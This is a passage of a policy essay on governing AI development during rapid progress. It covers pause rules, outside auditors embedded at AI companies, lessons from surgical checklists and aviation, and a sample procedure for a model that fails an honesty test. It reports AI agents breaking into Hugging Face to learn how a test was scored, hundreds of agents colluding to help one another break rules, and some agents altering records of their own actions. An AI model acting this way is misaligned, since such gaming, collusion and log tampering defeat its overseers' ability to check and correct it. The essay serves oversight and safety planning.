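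OpenAI's *Our principles* argues that the company will have to update its positions because the future is so unpredictable, and promises to be open about changes. Leaders who decide when the time comes would have better evidence, but they would also be under more pressure. Suppose AI companies face 200 decisions about whether to pause, pausing is right in half of them, and a rule written early gives the right answer 75% of the time. Leaders who look at each case judge correctly 90% of the time, but pressure makes them go ahead in 40% of the cases where they think they should pause.

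| | Wrong decisions to go ahead | Wrong decisions to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule | 25 | 25 |
| Judgment under pressure | 46 | 6 |

The totals are almost the same, but judgment leads to nearly twice as many wrong decisions to go ahead, which are probably the more dangerous kind. If pressure changed only 10% of the decisions to pause, judgment would do better than the rule on both counts, with 19 and 9 errors.

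Kydland and Prescott preferred rules, and suggested keeping them simple so that everyone could see when a government broke one. They also wanted changes to be slow except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long in crunch time, but a company could let itself tighten a safety rule at once and make any loosening wait 30 days. With that delay, if OpenAI had loosened a rule on August 7, the change would have come too late for Astra's release 27 days later. But a company would also have to wait 30 days to correct a needlessly strict rule.

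### Who can undo the promise?

A waiting period helps little if the people who want to break the rule can also abolish the waiting period. Precommitments differ in who has that power:

| Device | Who can undo it | What makes that costly |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The company's leaders | Very little, since outsiders may never find out |
| Public pledge | The company's leaders | Criticism, and staff who might leave |
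| Contract | The company and the other party together | Money, if the other party insists on it |
| Outside auditor | Often the company, by ending or limiting the audit | Suspicion about why it did so |
| Law | Legislators | The time and votes needed to change it |

OpenAI and Anthropic made their pledges publicly, so people noticed when the companies fell short of them or changed them, but neither company needed anyone's permission to do so. A pledge shared by several companies would reduce the pressure from rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a coordinated pause with staff in September.

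On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

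A contract could work more like the Denver clinic's letter. A company might give a large sum to a third party, who would donate it to charity if the company trained a model past a threshold without the agreed safeguards. The company would have to choose the third party carefully, because an investor who stood to profit from the model would probably agree to cancel the contract.

Laws are harder to undo than voluntary commitments and can also bind rivals, which may be why companies under pressure have started asking for them. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, as Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments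 and international bodies.

A law that holds companies to their own policies still lets them choose what to promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Both documents describe the same level of hacking ability in almost the same words. But the Frontier Governance Framework's section on safety measures only rules out deploying a model while the remaining risk is too high, and contains no automatic halt to development.

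A developer can also change the framework the law requires, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the fine alone would be unlikely to stop it from continuing when a rival is close behind.

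## Does outside scrutiny survive speed and secrecy?

A fine for breaking a safety framework matters only if somebody outside the company finds out. Outsiders can also catch mistakes that a company's own staff have missed or grown used to. But they have to see the work early enough to change what the company does.

### How outsiders lose sight of the work

AI companies can use their strongest models in-house long before releasing them to the public, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that almost nobody governs this stage, although the most advanced systems will appear there first. Apollo worried that a misaligned system could help build its own successors, and that a few people could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing.

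Developers never release some internal models. About 95% of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A rule requiring outside tests before release would not have covered that model.

Internal models may also run with fewer protections. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning that Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI gave journalists that autumn. Chan said that models inside the companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing and that companies had not put internal safeguards in place. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name one. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's Claude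 models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

It makes sense to switch some safeguards off in a hacking test, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But Chan's point still holds that if a company tests a model with its safeguards on and then uses it with them off, the published results come from different conditions than those of actual use.

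Cotra and her interviewer at 80,000 Hours discussed whether outsiders could buy access to the best models at all during an intelligence explosion. A company using all its chips to build the next model would slow that work each time it sold access. Even if it did sell access, customers could question the model but couldn't see how the company trained it or what the model was doing inside the company.

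Outsiders sometimes see evidence they can't share. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

A careful review can also be out of date by the time it is published. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's mid-July models came out 113 days later, on November 5. If progress were ten times as fast as in 2024, those 113 days would bring as much progress as about three years at the 2024 pace.

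### Six days at OpenAI

METR's Hugging Face investigation tested what outsiders can do at short notice. Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after the company disclosed the break-in. They spent six days at its offices over the next three weeks.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had sent one another. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

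OpenAI also set the dates METR could examine, from June 26 to July 13. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes, so METR did not check OpenAI's account of the warnings the company missed.

The investigators still found out a lot within those limits. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help other agents. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions, though METR found only small trials of this.

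OpenAI published its own report on the same day, August 26. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and that METR's revealed far more about the agents' motives and cooperation. Those details affect what OpenAI should fix, because repairing one test might stop single agents from cheating on it but would do less about hundreds of agents willing to help one another break rules.

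The investigators also got better evidence by asking for it. At first they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Records chosen that way couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a broader search.

Nobody could read all 1,300 records. If each held only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one and 65 working years for all of them. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that took a while to notice, and they often accepted the attackers' view of their own actions. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule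 out that the agents doing its analysis had lied.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR said OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. Concern about future access may have affected the report more than OpenAI's redactions did. METR admitted that it had considered whether the report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

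### Readers who needed no invitation

On May 22, 2020, the medical journal The Lancet published a paper on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company that said it had records of about 96,000 patients from 671 hospitals. The paper linked the drug to more deaths, and three days later the World Health Organization announced that it had paused its own trial of the drug.

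Readers soon noticed figures that couldn't be right. The paper counted 73 deaths in a handful of Australian hospitals by April 21, when the whole country had recorded only 67. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter that listed problems and asked for the data. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors its full dataset, citing confidentiality. On June 4, 13 days after publication, three of the paper's four authors, all but Surgisphere's founder, retracted it.

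These readers compared published figures with public ones, without ever seeing the patient records. The journal's reviewers could have done the same. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's redacted evidence this way because they don't have the figures.

The refusal to share data prevented an audit, so the three authors could no longer vouch for their paper. Anthropic, by contrast, can withhold its data and still have METR vouch for the conclusion, so the public has to trust METR.

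The Surgisphere retraction was unusually quick. Many retractions take years, and thousands of doctors cared about the answer in this case. Even so, it came too late to prevent a nine-day pause in the trial, which the World Health Organization lifted on June 3. That delay is much easier to undo than the training of a dangerous model.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the sensitive parts and publish their conclusions. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом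 на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

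| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Delay | METR's November assessment came out a week after its work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
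| Right to discuss the limits | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain its conditions and limits |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense if a finding would help attackers, but a company could also use the time to release the model under review.

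NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics among AI safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met the promise, but thinks it chose credible assessors and deserves some credit because nobody forced it to act. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed Apollo's pilot so much that the team may not be able to reach a definite answer. Apollo's right to explain these limits is valuable because the public might otherwise assume that if Apollo found no problems, none exist.

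Anthropic's terms are stronger on paper, but they don't guarantee that the public will see much. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made only five redactions, and METR thought publishing those passages would have added little. Anthropic redacted far more of the November assessment, probably because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. For that assessment, it could redact any non-public information. The narrower redaction categories announced in October might have kept some of the evidence public, though they include model architecture.

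METR's access was still useful because it allowed a comparison that readers of the public report could not make. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version, but said in the private version that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

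*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments and recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it does need their permission for access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

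### Publish more, or lock more away?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies should publish almost everything about how they train AI, including their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but keep customers' conversations private. He thinks this would improve safety research and make it easier for outsiders to spot dangerous practices. It would also let people find out which values a company was giving its AI.

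Christiano fears that theft would leave careful companies unable to slow down. That is a reason for companies to keep their methods secret, because publishing them would give thieves some of what they would otherwise have to steal.

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree less than they seem to, because Kokotajlo wants companies to publish as part of his proposed deal between the United States and China, while Christiano is describing a race without a deal. Christiano also told Patel that companies' risk assessment is probably not good enough to notice when things start to go wrong, which is a reason to let more people check for problems.

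Without a deal, a company can still publish some things with little risk to security. Rivals learn very little about how to build a model from a report that it cheated on 4% of its tasks. Alignment techniques are harder to share without helping rivals, because many of them also make a better product.

### Middle courses in a short window

One compromise is to show the secrets only to people the company or a government has vetted. The UK Parliament is trying a version of this. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) accepted that withholding the full report makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. The first request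 and refusal took a week, about 5% of a 4.8-month window.

Vetted reviewers see more than the public, but there are few of them. Suppose each reader of a published summary has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw. Six readers would find it about 6% of the time, and 500 would find it about 99% of the time. Six vetted reviewers who could see all the data, each with a 20% chance, would find it about 74% of the time. These figures assume that people notice flaws independently, which is less likely for six colleagues than for 500 strangers. Nobody would have known in advance which readers to invite to check the Surgisphere paper.

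Each extra reviewer also adds a way for information to leak. Thieves stole a METR access key for public models in 2026, and somebody later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Six reviewers using company laptops in the company's offices would probably add little to the risk its staff already pose. Sending files to a parliament or a university could add more.

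Delaying publication works best if rivals are close behind. If a company is one month ahead, its rivals will have roughly caught up a month later, so publishing its methods then gives away less, and outsiders would still have 3.8 months of the window to use them. If the company is three months ahead and waits three months, outsiders would have less than two months to read the work, test it and object.

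The review itself takes time too:

| Review | Days | Share of a 4.8-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere paper, from publication to retraction | 13 | 9% |
| Hugging Face investigation, from agreement to report | 28 | 19% |
| Anthropic's research speed, from METR's first day to report | 85 | 58% |
| Anthropic's mid-July models, from the date assessed to review | 113 | 77% |

More staff might shorten some of these delays. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team behind the 85-day assessment at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. But new reviewers would need training, and the company's researchers would have to find time to answer their questions.

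Reviewers can also start before anything goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered participating companies' most capable internal models, whether or not the companies planned to release them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, but this report did not come out until May. According to The Decoder, METR suggests narrow early investigations after an incident to establish basic facts, because a full investigation could take weeks or months.

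An embedded reviewer who sees a model fail an honesty test could warn the company's leaders the same day and, if the terms allowed it, a regulator as well. The evidence could follow weeks later. The regulator would then have to decide how much to trust six people whose work nobody else had been able to check.

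## What do checklists, drills and prepared procedures achieve?

A warning helps only if the people who receive it know what to do next. A company can work out much of that beforehand and write it down, as airlines and hospitals do. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from surgery.

### The surgical checklist

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes how eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and the number of sponges. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

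The study had no control group. It compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it, so something else might have improved in the meantime, and staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Better timing of antibiotics easily explains the improvement at one of the poorer hospitals, where the share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at one hospital in a rich country, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured. That figure didn't change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, perhaps because of better communication or by chance.

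Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, and found no significant change. A randomised trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, gave a more favourable result. They introduced the checklist in random order to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals.

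| Place | Complications before and after | Deaths before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Ontario | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
| Norway | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |

Members of the original team and the Ontario team argued in the BMJ about the difference (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, from the original team, think the Ontario team measured the results too soon. The Ontario figures also included many minor operations, such as eye surgery, after which few patients die with or without a checklist. They add that a rule can change what hospitals record more than how surgical teams work. When England made the checklist compulsory without much support, hospitals recorded very high use, but many teams didn't use it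 meaningfully.

Urbach and Justin Dimick reply that the most impressive results come from hospitals or patients that researchers selected afterwards. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a long training programme, but the checklist had no effect on deaths statewide. Hospitals that finish such a programme probably differ from others. Urbach and Dimick also criticise the Norwegian trial for leaving out patients whose teams didn't follow the checklist.

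The checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but it is hard to believe that it halves deaths. Ontario's confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. An AI company that orders every team to fill in a safety form before a training run could easily get the same result as England, with completed forms and little change in behaviour.

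### Checklists in an emergency

To test whether checklists help in a crisis, when there is less time to read them than in routine operations, researchers had 17 operating-room teams handle simulated emergencies, such as a severe allergic reaction or a gas bubble in the blood. Each team had written checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. AHRQ (2013), the US health research agency that funded the trial, reported that teams missed 6% of critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

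If an emergency has ten critical steps and each miss is independent, a team with a checklist would complete all ten about 54% of the time, compared with about 7% for a team working from memory.

Other simulations had similar results. The Australian trial *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?* found that an emergency handbook cut errors by 54%. These results fit the evidence that acute stress weakens working memory, since a written list leaves people with less to remember.

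*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* says that researchers have mainly studied crisis checklists in simulations, because real crises are rare and unexpected. The simulations measured whether teams took the recommended steps, but could not measure whether patients survived. The teams with checklists also had one that fitted the emergency. In real hospitals, people often don't use such aids consistently even when they have them, according to *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019).

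### When the checklist doesn't fit

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of large birds soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. Roughly three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but it was written for a failure at high altitude, with plenty of time to restart them. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the pilots completed nine of the 15 steps in the first part and never reached the other two parts.

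The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and concluded that the pilots had still been right to use the checklist, because nothing in their handbook fitted better. But they also lost time on it, because its early steps were for restarting the engines. The engines were too badly damaged to restart, and the pilots had no instrument that could show this. The findings appear in FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025).

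Sullenberger didn't follow the checklist step by step, and the crew never finished it, but he did start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. This kept the plane's electrical power on and its stall-protection software running. The NTSB thought the pilots would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, and it recommended that manufacturers write one.

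Some of the written guidance was also unrealistic. The plane's certification for water landings assumed that it would be descending at 3.5 feet per second when it touched down, but it hit the river descending at 12.5. Nobody had been required to check whether pilots could meet all the targets for such a landing, and the NTSB found that the average pilot without engine power probably couldn't. Luck also helped, because the plane happened to carry rafts for long flights over water. This route didn't require them, but about 64 people used them.

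The same report cites a NASA review of incidents that aviation staff reported voluntarily. Crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those with a good checklist, but only about 7% of the others. The difference can't be due entirely to the checklists, because emergencies that nobody has written a checklist for are probably stranger and harder.

An AI company can't write a procedure for every surprise, but it can put the most useful actions first in each one, in case staff don't finish it. It can also have staff try out each procedure before they need it.

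### Procedures that don't need a diagnosis

After an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the nuclear industry found another way to prepare for the unexpected. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the plant stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators thought the valve was shut because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they also thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

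US nuclear plants used to organise their emergency procedures by type of accident. Operators had to work out what had gone wrong before they could find the right instructions, and at Three Mile Island they misdiagnosed the problem. US regulators then had plants rewrite their procedures to start from symptoms. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators keep checking six basic functions in order of importance, beginning with whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core is getting enough cooling. If a function is failing, they work to restore it, whatever the cause.

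Serious accidents are too rare to show how much safer this made reactors. The method also depends on working instruments, and at Fukushima in 2011, flooding cut off power to many that operators needed.

AI developers could use the same approach. If an agent gets onto the internet without permission, the cause might be a bug, a careless instruction or an aim of its own. Staff can cut its access, save its records and look for other copies before they know the cause. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI let testing resume once staff had repaired what they thought was a security fault.

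A reactor has a fairly well understood safe state, though, and it can't fake its readings, as a model with hidden aims might.

### What drills reveal, and what happens afterwards

In October 2016, about 950 people from the UK government, health services and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic. It showed that the country's plans could not cope with one, and the official report listed 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, when Covid-19 had killed tens of thousands of people in Britain, the government had finished acting on eight of them. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

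The exercise also gave participants no practice in stopping the disease from spreading. It began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, so they practised coping with huge numbers of sick people instead. Earlier that year, a smaller exercise about a coronavirus had looked at quarantine and contact tracing.

Drills can find weaknesses, but somebody still has to fix them. A company could give every problem a named owner and a deadline, then repeat the drill to see whether the repair worked.

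In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises in which officials and companies talked through imaginary security incidents involving AI, and it published a playbook based on them in January 2025. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*. Such discussions can show who would call whom, but not whether a shutdown command works. AI developers seem to have published very little about drills in which staff stop a running model. A drill with a harmless agent might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before it failed in September 2026.

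### What can AI developers prepare?

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, by Josh Clymer, recommends that a responsible developer spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI makes AI software research about three times faster. Clymer reasons that models probably pose little extreme risk before then. He ranks preparations by how much safety they provide for the resources they take, whether other developers could use them, and how much they benefit from starting early. His top priorities include better ways to test whether AI is aligned, to supervise work that people find hard to judge, and to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI can do.

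Security also ranks highly. Clymer suggests improving it in steps, because a company that prepares only for the most skilled attackers might fail and end up with little protection against weaker ones. He favours measures that other developers can copy, since thieves can choose the company with the weakest defences.

There may not be much of this preparation period left. Clymer guesses that tripling the speed of software research would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.5 times. Lifland and colleagues put the speedup from AI at Anthropic at about 1.7 times in October 2026. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are comparable, Anthropic could already have reached the point where dealing with current risks deserves a much larger share of effort.

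When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80% of her organisation's grants went to salaries, but she suggested that in a few years most of the money might be better spent on AI labour. At $4 an hour, the cost of an agent in Chen and colleagues' study, $1 billion would pay for about 71,000 agents running day and night for 4.8 months. That assumes somebody will sell the computing power, so a funder would need contracts for it as well as savings.

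Companies could also schedule the steady rise in safety's share of AI labour that Cotra wants. Suppose a company starts at 1% and doubles the share each month until it reaches 16%. If capabilities research slows in proportion, the company would take about ten days longer to cross a gap that would otherwise take 4.8 months. Most of the safety labour would arrive late, when AI is more capable but less time remains to use the results.

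Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers preparation outside the companies. It recommends building and testing AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI. It also recommends that more people learn about an intelligence explosion beforehand, so they have less to catch up on when they have to make decisions. Superintelligent AI could do some of this work later, but some of the problems will arrive before it exists.

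People can test many of these preparations as well as plan them:

| Preparation | Work to do beforehand | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Getting safety research from AI | Find out which tasks AI does well and how to check them | Do reviewers catch planted errors? |
| Security | Limit access to models and harden the chips | Can hired attackers steal a dummy model? |
| Money and computing power | Sign contracts and decide who can approve spending | Can a funder start 1,000 agents within a day? |
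| Safety's share of labour | Publish a schedule and define what counts | Does an auditor get the same figure as the company? |
| Government use of AI | Approve tools and train officials | Can an official get useful advice within an hour? |

### A one-page procedure

Suppose a company plans to start a large training run in a week. Its current model, which is writing and checking much of the code for the run, then fails an honesty test. The company might have this page ready:

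| Part | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model gives 20 or more deceptive answers to 1,000 test questions. |
| Owner | The head of model testing, or the deputy on duty. Neither works on the training run. |
| Within an hour | Put the run on hold. Stop the model from writing or approving code for it. Save the model, its answers and its records. |
| Within a day | Tell the chief executive and the outside reviewers. List the work the model has done since it last passed. |
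| Days 2 to 5 | One team looks for the cause. Another rechecks the listed work without the model's help, starting with the most important. |
| Resume if | The outside reviewers accept the explanation, the recheck leaves no serious problem open, and the repaired model gives fewer than 20 deceptive answers to 1,000 new questions. |
| Or resume if | An older model that passed the test takes over the work, and people have rechecked the existing code. |
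| Otherwise | The run stays on hold, and safety researchers get its chips for a week. |
| Final decision | The chief executive decides in writing, with every objection attached. |

The company can take the first-hour actions without a diagnosis, but it needs one before resuming with the same model. The second route lets the company proceed if nobody can find the cause. Reassigning the chips beforehand removes one argument for starting the run anyway, which is that expensive equipment would otherwise stand idle.

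The threshold of 20 is only an example. If a normal model answers deceptively 1% of the time and its answers are independent, it would trigger the procedure by chance in about 0.3% of tests. A model that deceives 3% of the time would trigger it in about 98% of tests.

The new questions matter because a model can pass by luck. A model that deceives 2% of the time has about a 47% chance of passing one test. If the team tested it three times and reported only the best result, the chance would rise to about 85%. So the company should also record every attempt and limit the number of retests.

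A week's delay would use up nearly a quarter of a one-month lead. Leaders who had agreed to the delay beforehand might still refuse it when the time came, as with other pledges. The page would also not help against a deceptive model that passed the test.

The company could rehearse the procedure by putting a fake failed result into its test system one weekend and telling only a few people beforehand. It might discover that the deputy on duty doesn't have permission to cut off the model's access, which is much easier to fix before a real failure.
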